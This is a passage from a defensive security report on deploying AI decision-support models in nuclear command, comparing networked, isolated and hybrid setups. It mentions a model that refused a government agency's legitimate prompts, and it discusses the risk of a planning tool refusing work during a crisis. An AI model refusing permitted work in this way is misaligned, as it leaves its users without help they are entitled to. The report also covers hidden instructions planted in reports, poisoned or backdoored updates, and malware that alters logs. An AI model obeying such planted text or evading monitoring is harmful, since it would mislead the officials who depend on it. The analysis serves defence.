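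For most nuclear commands this would be a lower priority than controlling drives. Every real case above involved ordinary equipment and ordinary staff habits.

### Updating the device safely

Staff have to break the isolation whenever they bring in new reports, a security patch or retrained weights. Two kinds of equipment can help them move this material from a connected network into the secure building.

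A data diode allows data to flow in one direction only. A typical one has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and no fibre running back, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. The receiver can't confirm that a file arrived, so the sender normally transmits it more than once or includes extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. A diode does not filter out malicious files.

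A cross-domain solution is a gateway that inspects data passing between networks of different classification. It may check a file's format, size and classification label, and rebuild a document as plain text to remove hidden code. It depends on software, so it can have flaws that a diode doesn't, and many installations use both. Neither can verify that a report is true. A sentence instructing the model to ignore certain ships would survive the rebuilding because it is also plain text.

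A careful update could then go as follows:

1. The release team puts everything the update needs into one package with a version number, and signs it.
2. A separate computer scans the package with several tools and rejects any type of file that is not on a short approved list.
3. The package crosses a diode or cross-domain solution to a transfer computer inside the secure building, which has no other connection.
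4. Two people copy it, encrypted, onto a new write-once disc. They stay with the disc, record its serial number, and destroy it after the update.
5. Staff install the package on a spare device identical to the live one. They check the signature again, run a fixed set of scenarios and compare the answers with those of the current version.
6. Two authorised people install it on the live device, which makes its own check of the signature and version number.
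7. The device keeps the previous approved version. If the new one misbehaves, staff return to the old one and keep a copy of the faulty version for investigators.

Stuxnet shows why no single step is enough. Langner reports that someone submitted a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a shared scanning service, in 2007, and that no antivirus company understood what it was. The second version used stolen digital certificates to pose as legitimate driver software, so it would also have passed a simple signature check. A test on a spare device might not have exposed it either, because the code attacked only when it detected particular equipment and conditions.

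The spare therefore has to match the live device as closely as possible, including its clock and stored data. This creates a second machine that holds secret data and needs the same protection. A spare loaded with invented reports would be safer to keep but worse at revealing code that activates only on real ones.

Write-once discs address the weakness that GoldenJackal exploited, because the isolated device can't add anything to a finished disc. The largest common ones hold about 100 gigabytes, enough for the compressed 70-billion-weight model. A day's reports would easily fit on one, since 500 plain-text reports of 400 words each take up little more than a megabyte.

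People are the least predictable part of the procedure. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites a 2018 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general of sites holding technical information on US defences against nuclear missiles. Officials there had failed to encrypt removable media or to enforce its encryption, though staff presumably knew how sensitive the information was. People will be tempted to skip a rule that adds an hour to every update, especially during a crisis. Leaving USB ports off the device is therefore more reliable than telling people not to use them.

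The device's version-number check would block staff from rolling back to an older version of the model in an emergency. To allow rollback, the device could accept only the immediately previous version, if several key-holders approve. The document store needs to be handled separately so that restoring last month's weights does not delete this month's reports.

### Why a one-way link conflicts with a twin

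A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, suits a tool that only receives data, such as a program that displays weather. Pogrebna and colleagues define a digital twin by its two-way flow of information, so a diode can't support everything they want the twin to do.

Suppose an inbound diode feeds reports to a twin in a sealed room. Officials in the room can still question the twin, enter their choices and see how the simulated crisis develops, because none of this needs an outgoing connection. The diode prevents the twin from automatically sending results or requests to other systems, so it can't query an intelligence database for a missing report or alert a sensor operator that two readings conflict. Staff outside would not receive a revised assessment until somebody carried it to them.

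An outbound diode lets the twin publish assessments and prevents anyone from using that link to alter the twin. However, the twin then receives no new data, and malware inside it could send secrets out through the diode.

Engineers can install one diode in each direction, but this restores two-way flow, so an attacker could again send commands in and get stolen data out. Two diodes with strict inspection at both are still safer than an ordinary network link, because each passes only the kinds of message its designers allowed. However, the result is a well-protected enclave, and a government should not describe it as an isolated device.

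A person can also serve as the return path. An officer might read the twin's assessment and type a three-line summary into the classified network. This limits how much can leak and gives the officer a chance to notice a strange answer. It is slow, and the officer could mistype or deliberately change the summary, so a second officer should compare it with the screen.

A device with no permanent link is closer to a conventional simulation that staff update occasionally. It may be adequate for replaying past crises or training officials, but its answers will be out of date between updates.

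### Theft and hardware tampering

The networked design divided keys and data between several places, but an isolated device may hold the weights, intelligence, settings and query logs together. A thief who takes it while it is unlocked gets all of them. Staff could also lose the device in an accident, or to an enemy if they use it on an aircraft or at a forward headquarters, and they can't erase it remotely.

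Disk encryption protects a device that is switched off, provided the key is stored elsewhere. One officer could keep the device and another the token that unlocks it. Encryption gives much less protection while the model is running, and a command that wants the tool ready within a minute of an alarm would probably leave it running most of the time.

The simplest precaution is to store less data on the device. Neither a portable copy for training nor a device that calculates missile trajectories needs current intelligence or the profiles of real leaders. Staff can also move query logs to a secure archive after each exercise.

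Tampering can be worse than theft, because the owners may go on using the device. Someone with a few hours alone with it might add a small circuit that records data, or replace a chip. The autumn 2025 attacks on confidential computing all required physical access, so the technology is weakest against the people who can still reach an isolated device. It works best against remote intruders, whom isolation already keeps out. Tampering can happen during manufacture, delivery, repair or storage. Buyers can reduce the risk by choosing units at random from a supplier's stock and photographing the circuit boards on arrival. Maintenance staff should always work in pairs, and nobody should send a faulty disk back to its manufacturer.

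FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, deals with part of this problem. A cryptographic module is the chip or box that stores keys and encrypts data. The standard has four levels, and their main physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering |
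| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase secret keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to get in from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

A Level 4 module could hold the key to the device's encrypted disk and erase that key if a thief drilled into the casing, leaving the thief with weights they couldn't decrypt. With a Level 2 module, the owners would learn about the intrusion only if they got the device back and examined the seals.

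The FIPS certificate covers the module but not the computer around it. A graphics processor holding 35 gigabytes of unencrypted weights normally sits outside the protected enclosure, so an intruder might attack its memory instead of the module. Builders could put the whole computer inside a tamper-detecting case, but a powerful processor needs air or liquid cooling, and every opening for it makes the case harder to seal. FIPS certification alone is also not enough for equipment that handles classified data, which needs NSA approval. The Pentagon has a separate anti-tamper programme for weapons technology, and most of its detailed requirements are not public.

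A rough landing, a flat battery or a technician's mistake might trigger the circuits that erase the keys, leaving officials without the tool. An adversary who could reach the device might trigger them deliberately just before an attack. A command post therefore needs a second device, and a spare key held by someone who can deliver it quickly but never travels with the device.

### Late patches and no remote monitoring

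People discover security flaws after a device enters service, and isolated machines get their patches late because somebody has to carry them in. Owners may also feel that patching an isolated machine is less urgent. Chatham House describes how the Conficker worm infected the French navy's internal network in January 2009 after staff had failed to install Microsoft updates. The worm affected logistics and communications, but the defence ministry denied reports that aircraft had been unable to download their flight plans. The American audit that found unencrypted drives also found a vulnerability that officials had detected in 1990 and never fixed.

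An unpatched flaw matters less on a device that no attacker can reach, and each patch could itself carry malicious code. Staff can reasonably skip patches for features they have removed. They should prioritize flaws in the programs that open incoming files, because an infected document would attack those programs. Patching can also conflict with certification. A change to the firmware of a FIPS-validated module may need another review, and until that review is complete, the owners must choose between the certified version and the patched one.

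The work of updating grows with the number of devices. If two people need three hours to update one device, a command with 20 devices would spend 120 working hours on each round. Some devices would receive the new version days before others. Meanwhile, officials at two command posts could ask the same question and get different answers, and in a crisis they might mistake the difference for tampering. Each screen should therefore show the model's version and the date of its latest report.

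Nobody can monitor an isolated device remotely. US law requires records of activity for the cyber defence of NC3, and these are most useful when specialists can compare them across many machines in real time. An isolated device can keep a log, but malware on it may alter the log before anyone reads it. If staff inspect the device once a week, a change made at a random moment will go unexamined for three and a half days on average, and for up to seven.

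Builders can add a small, separate recorder that receives log entries through a one-way data diode. Malware could add false entries but not erase earlier ones. Staff could read the recorder daily without touching the model. Sending the entries to a central security team would bring specialists in sooner, but the entries might reveal when leaders used the tool, and the outgoing link would give malware a way to leak data. A command could instead send only a fixed-length status message at fixed times and have someone visit whenever a message was missing or indicated a fault.

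## Choosing between networked and offline deployment

Connecting a decision-support model to a network gives it current data and allows constant monitoring, but it also gives remote attackers a way in. An isolated device shuts them out, but its data is older and its owners discover faults later. A government can also use a hybrid of the two. In the one considered here, the model receives intelligence reports continuously through a one-way feed, but staff change its weights, software and settings only during scheduled visits. The model has no outbound connection, so an officer carries or retypes the results.

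No public test has compared these arrangements in a nuclear command, so the table is a judgement based on published attacks and how the equipment works. It assumes that the operators are competent and that the attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

| | Networked twin | Isolated device | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Weakest, because thieves can work remotely and record traffic | Strongest, unless someone takes the device | Strong, though an adversary may record the incoming feed |
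| Resistance to tampering | Many ways in, several of them remote | Attackers need an insider, a carried file or a compromised supplier | Nobody can change the weights remotely, but false reports can arrive at any hour |
| Freshness | Seconds to minutes | Days to weeks | Reports are minutes old, weights may be months old |
| Availability during an attack | Depends on links and key servers | Keeps running if it has power and a spare | Keeps running without the feed, on ageing data |
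| Detection of compromise | Fastest | Slowest | Fast for the feed, slow for the model |
| Consistency between copies | One version everywhere | Copies drift apart | Same reports everywhere, but weights differ while staff are updating |

### Where the ranking reverses

An isolated device loses its secrecy advantage once people carry it around, because a thief could take everything on it at once. A server in a guarded building is harder to steal, even if it is networked.

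Isolation can also prolong the effects of past tampering. If an agency learns that one of its sources was a double agent, the operators of a networked version of the model can withdraw that source's reports from every site within the hour. With 20 isolated devices and one team that can visit two a day, the last device would keep using the false reports for 10 working days.

Fresh data is usually better, but during a deception campaign the newest reports are the ones the adversary most wants officials to believe. If staff keep an offline copy of the model last updated before the campaign began, they can ask it and the networked copy the same question and see how much the newer reports changed the assessment.

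An isolated device keeps working when an attacker jams the links, but when there is no jamming it is less reliable than a networked model, because a data centre has spare servers and technicians on site. If one device is out of service 5% of the time, adding a second cuts the time with neither working to 0.25%, provided they fail independently. A faulty update installed on both would remove most of that benefit.

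The network's advantage in detecting attacks depends on the defenders keeping control of the monitoring. Security software often has deep access to every machine it monitors, so a skilled intruder may compromise it first and then hide the rest of the attack. A sealed copy of the model in a safe would then be a better reference than any live log.

### When two copies disagree

Suppose two command posts ask their isolated devices how likely a neighbouring state is to attack within a week, and get answers of 15% and 40%. One device may have newer reports or newer model weights, random sampling may have affected the answers, or someone may have tampered with one of the devices.

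If the devices use identical hardware and keep their previous approved version, staff can narrow this down:

1. Turn off the randomness on both devices and ask again.
2. Restrict both to the reports that they have in common.
3. Run the same approved version of the model on both.

If the answers now match, staff can undo these steps one at a time to see which one removed the difference. If the answers still differ, staff should stop using both devices and check their files. A match doesn't rule out tampering, because a poisoned update could have caused the difference between the versions.

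This could easily take half an hour, which is acceptable in planning but not during a missile warning. Officials need to agree on a rule for warnings in advance, and the safest one is to ignore both copies and go back to the separate sensor reports.

A majority vote would be a poor way to resolve disagreements between offline devices. If three of five devices have received a poisoned update, those three will agree with one another and outvote the two sound ones. A networked model avoids such disagreements because every site sees the same output, but for the same reason, agreement between sites is no evidence that the output is correct.

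### How often to update an isolated device

Each transfer to an isolated device could introduce a malicious file or a mistake, but the model's data becomes more out of date every day without a transfer. An owner might balance these risks with a simple formula. Let *h* be the expected harm from one transfer, meaning the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. Assume that the daily harm from stale data starts at zero after each update and grows by *s* every day.

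If staff update the device every *T* days, transfers cost *h*/*T* a day on average. The harm from stale data rises steadily from zero to *sT*, so it averages *sT*/2. The average daily harm is therefore:

*h*/*T* + *sT*/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives *T* = √(2*h*/*s*). To illustrate with arbitrary units of harm, suppose *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.02. The best interval is then √100, or 10 days. If better inspection cuts *h* to 0.25, the best interval halves to five days.

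| Days between updates | Average daily harm, *h* = 1 | Average daily harm, *h* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Nobody can measure *h* or *s* for a nuclear tool, but the result is not very sensitive to errors in estimating them. An owner who overestimates *h* by a factor of four will wait twice as long as necessary, but the average harm will be only 25% above the minimum. Updating daily would be a much worse mistake, causing five times the minimum harm when *h* = 1.

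The formula also helps explain the appeal of the hybrid. Reports and weights have different values of *h* and *s*, so they should have different schedules. A plain-text report is fairly easy to inspect and goes out of date quickly. With *h* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.02, the best interval is one day. New weights are hard to inspect, and the old ones may remain adequate for a long time. With *h* = 4 and *s* = 0.001, the best interval is 89 days. A one-way feed lowers *h* further, making continuous delivery of reports more reasonable.

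In a crisis, *s* could jump. If it rose a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2, the best interval would fall from 10 days to one. But *h* might also rise, because an adversary would be trying harder and staff would be hurrying. If both rose a hundredfold, the best interval would still be 10 days, but the average harm at that interval would be 100 times greater, so no update schedule could make the tool as safe as it was in peacetime.

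The formula omits several other factors. A bad transfer does harm until somebody finds it, so the total harm depends on how well staff check the device between visits. Data also ages unevenly. A leader's death, for example, can make a profile useless overnight. The formula also treats attacks as random, but an adversary who knows the schedule can prepare a file for the next visit, or provoke a small crisis so that staff make a rushed, unplanned one.

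### Three uses

#### A training simulator

Pogrebna and colleagues want training platforms that adjust to real-time data and make officials more aware of their cognitive limits. Most of that training doesn't need live data. An official can learn that they cling to first impressions of an enemy from an invented crisis as well as from a current one. If *h* is 1 and the harm from stale data grows by only 0.0002 a day, the best interval between updates is 100 days, so an isolated device is the natural choice.

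A thief would gain little from a simulator that runs on invented reports, apart from records of how real officials behaved under pressure. Tampering is also a risk, because a simulator altered to reward early escalation might teach a habit that outlasts the exercise. Instructors can guard against this by deciding beforehand what outcomes would be reasonable. If several command posts need to train together, technicians can connect their devices for the day in a closed network isolated from every live system.

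#### A peacetime planning tool

The hybrid suits a planner who asks how a rival might react to a new deployment, because the planner needs recent reports but has days to check the answer. Reports arrive through the one-way feed, staff replace the weights a few times a year, and analysts compare the tool's summary with the originals before anyone acts on it. If operators suspect the feed, they can disconnect it and keep using the device in isolation, with data that was current until then. Connecting an isolated device safely in the middle of a crisis would be much harder.

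An office that uses the tool once a month could manage with an isolated device and update it before each session. The case for a network is stronger when several headquarters must revise one plan together, because copies updated even a day apart could lead them to plan for different situations.

#### A tool consulted during a warning

With data that is 10 minutes old, officials would miss between a third and two-thirds of what happens during a warning of 15 to 30 minutes. A tool that assesses an attack in progress therefore needs a live feed and can't run on an isolated device. The feed can be one-way, with sensor data coming in and the result appearing on a screen in the same room.

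The kind of software matters more here than whether it is networked or offline. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A trajectory program with fixed equations can meet that standard, but a language model that interprets a rival's intentions can't yet.

Narrow AI tools also go out of date. Mishra and Reiner point out that they often need retraining when their environment changes, so a program that learned to recognise existing missiles might misjudge a new type. Staff have to install and test the retrained version before an alarm, because there is no time afterwards. Officials still need the separate sensor reports that dual phenomenology relies on.

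### The best argument for each arrangement

The best argument for networked deployment is that people can find and correct mistakes quickly. Specialists can monitor every copy of the model at once, withdraw a false report and replace a faulty model. An offline device can mislead its users even if no intruder has tampered with it. For example, if it last received reports before a rival fleet returned to port, it may describe, with high confidence, a threat that no longer exists.

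Supporters of offline deployment can reply that officials can see when data is stale. An experienced official will allow for a report that the screen shows is nine days old, but the screen cannot show that somebody changed a threshold last night. A command that expects a capable enemy might reasonably accept large errors from stale data to avoid smaller errors from hidden tampering.

A hybrid deployment puts the strictest limits on the model's weights and settings, where a single change can affect every later answer, but accepts reports through a feed because analysts can read them directly. It costs more to run than either alternative because staff need procedures for both the feed and site visits, and it is poorly suited to aircraft. A forged report or hidden instruction can still arrive through the feed at any time.

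### The case for keeping these models out of crisis decisions

The first argument for exclusion is that a model's answer may save officials little time in the last few minutes if they check it against the original evidence. Without that check, they rely on something that an adversary may have altered and that nobody could test on a real nuclear attack. Pogrebna and colleagues support digital twins but warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without examining it. They describe how officials under pressure might escalate because AI had mistaken a routine military exercise for an aggressive move. They want rigorous testing in realistic simulations before any such system goes live.

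The main objection is that people also make bad decisions in a crisis, through groupthink, fixed ideas about the enemy and overload. A model's output might include an innocent explanation that nobody in the room had considered. STRATCOM's March 2025 statement to the Senate is broadly consistent with this view. Mishra and Reiner quote its promise to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

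The disagreement is about whether a model would correct more human errors than it would add errors that nobody catches. There is no public evidence on this for nuclear crises. Until there is, excluding models is the better default when officials have only minutes, at least for models that judge intentions or recommend a response. The case for exclusion is weaker in a crisis that lasts for days, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, because analysts then have time to read the source material and challenge the model's conclusions.

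Excluding the model would also be difficult in practice. Staff who use a planning tool every day may consult it privately when an alarm comes, and officials will remember its earlier output. A command should therefore hold regular exercises without the model, so that people find out how much they depend on it before a real alert.

### Can the supplier alter or switch off the model?

The choice between networked and offline deployment does not settle how much control the model's developer keeps. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this issue in court in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on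 3 March.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records much of what each side said about the technology. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would change or shut off the Pentagon's access before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's [Department of War's] true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new version of the model.

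Anthropic relied on a declaration by its head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who stated that the company only supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government version records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't read them, and the feature can't affect the model's behaviour.

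The government offered no evidence against this account, and Judge Rita Lin treated it as undisputed. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful under the statute before her, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also observed that many defence suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected.

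Lin noted that the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. Published experiments suggest a reason, since ordinary tests often miss backdoors. But this applies to every company's models, so a nuclear command couldn't remove the risk by changing suppliers. It would have to treat each new version from any supplier as a new product and count the supplier's access to the update as part of *h*.

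In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, upholding a parallel exclusion under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the government didn't need to show a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation. The majority's reasoning, as described there, concerns restrictions trained into the model, not remote access to a deployed copy. The commentary adds that a developer who can push software updates could now count as a supply-chain risk.

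On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

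Restrictions that a company trains into a model are part of its weights, so they still apply when the model runs on an isolated device. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If a planning tool refused to compare nuclear options during a crisis, its users would be no better off than if it were switched off. Testers should therefore put realistic questions to a model, including the most unpleasant ones, before a command accepts it.

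Contract terms can also limit a tool that the supplier has no technical means of controlling. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the company's restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond its usage policies. Even so, officials with 15 minutes of warning can't wait for a supplier's permission. Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

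A government can also cut off its agencies' access to a model. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Under the same deadline, a nuclear command that depended on one company's model would have to test and approve a replacement within 180 days. Keeping a second model from another supplier approved and ready to install would be safer.
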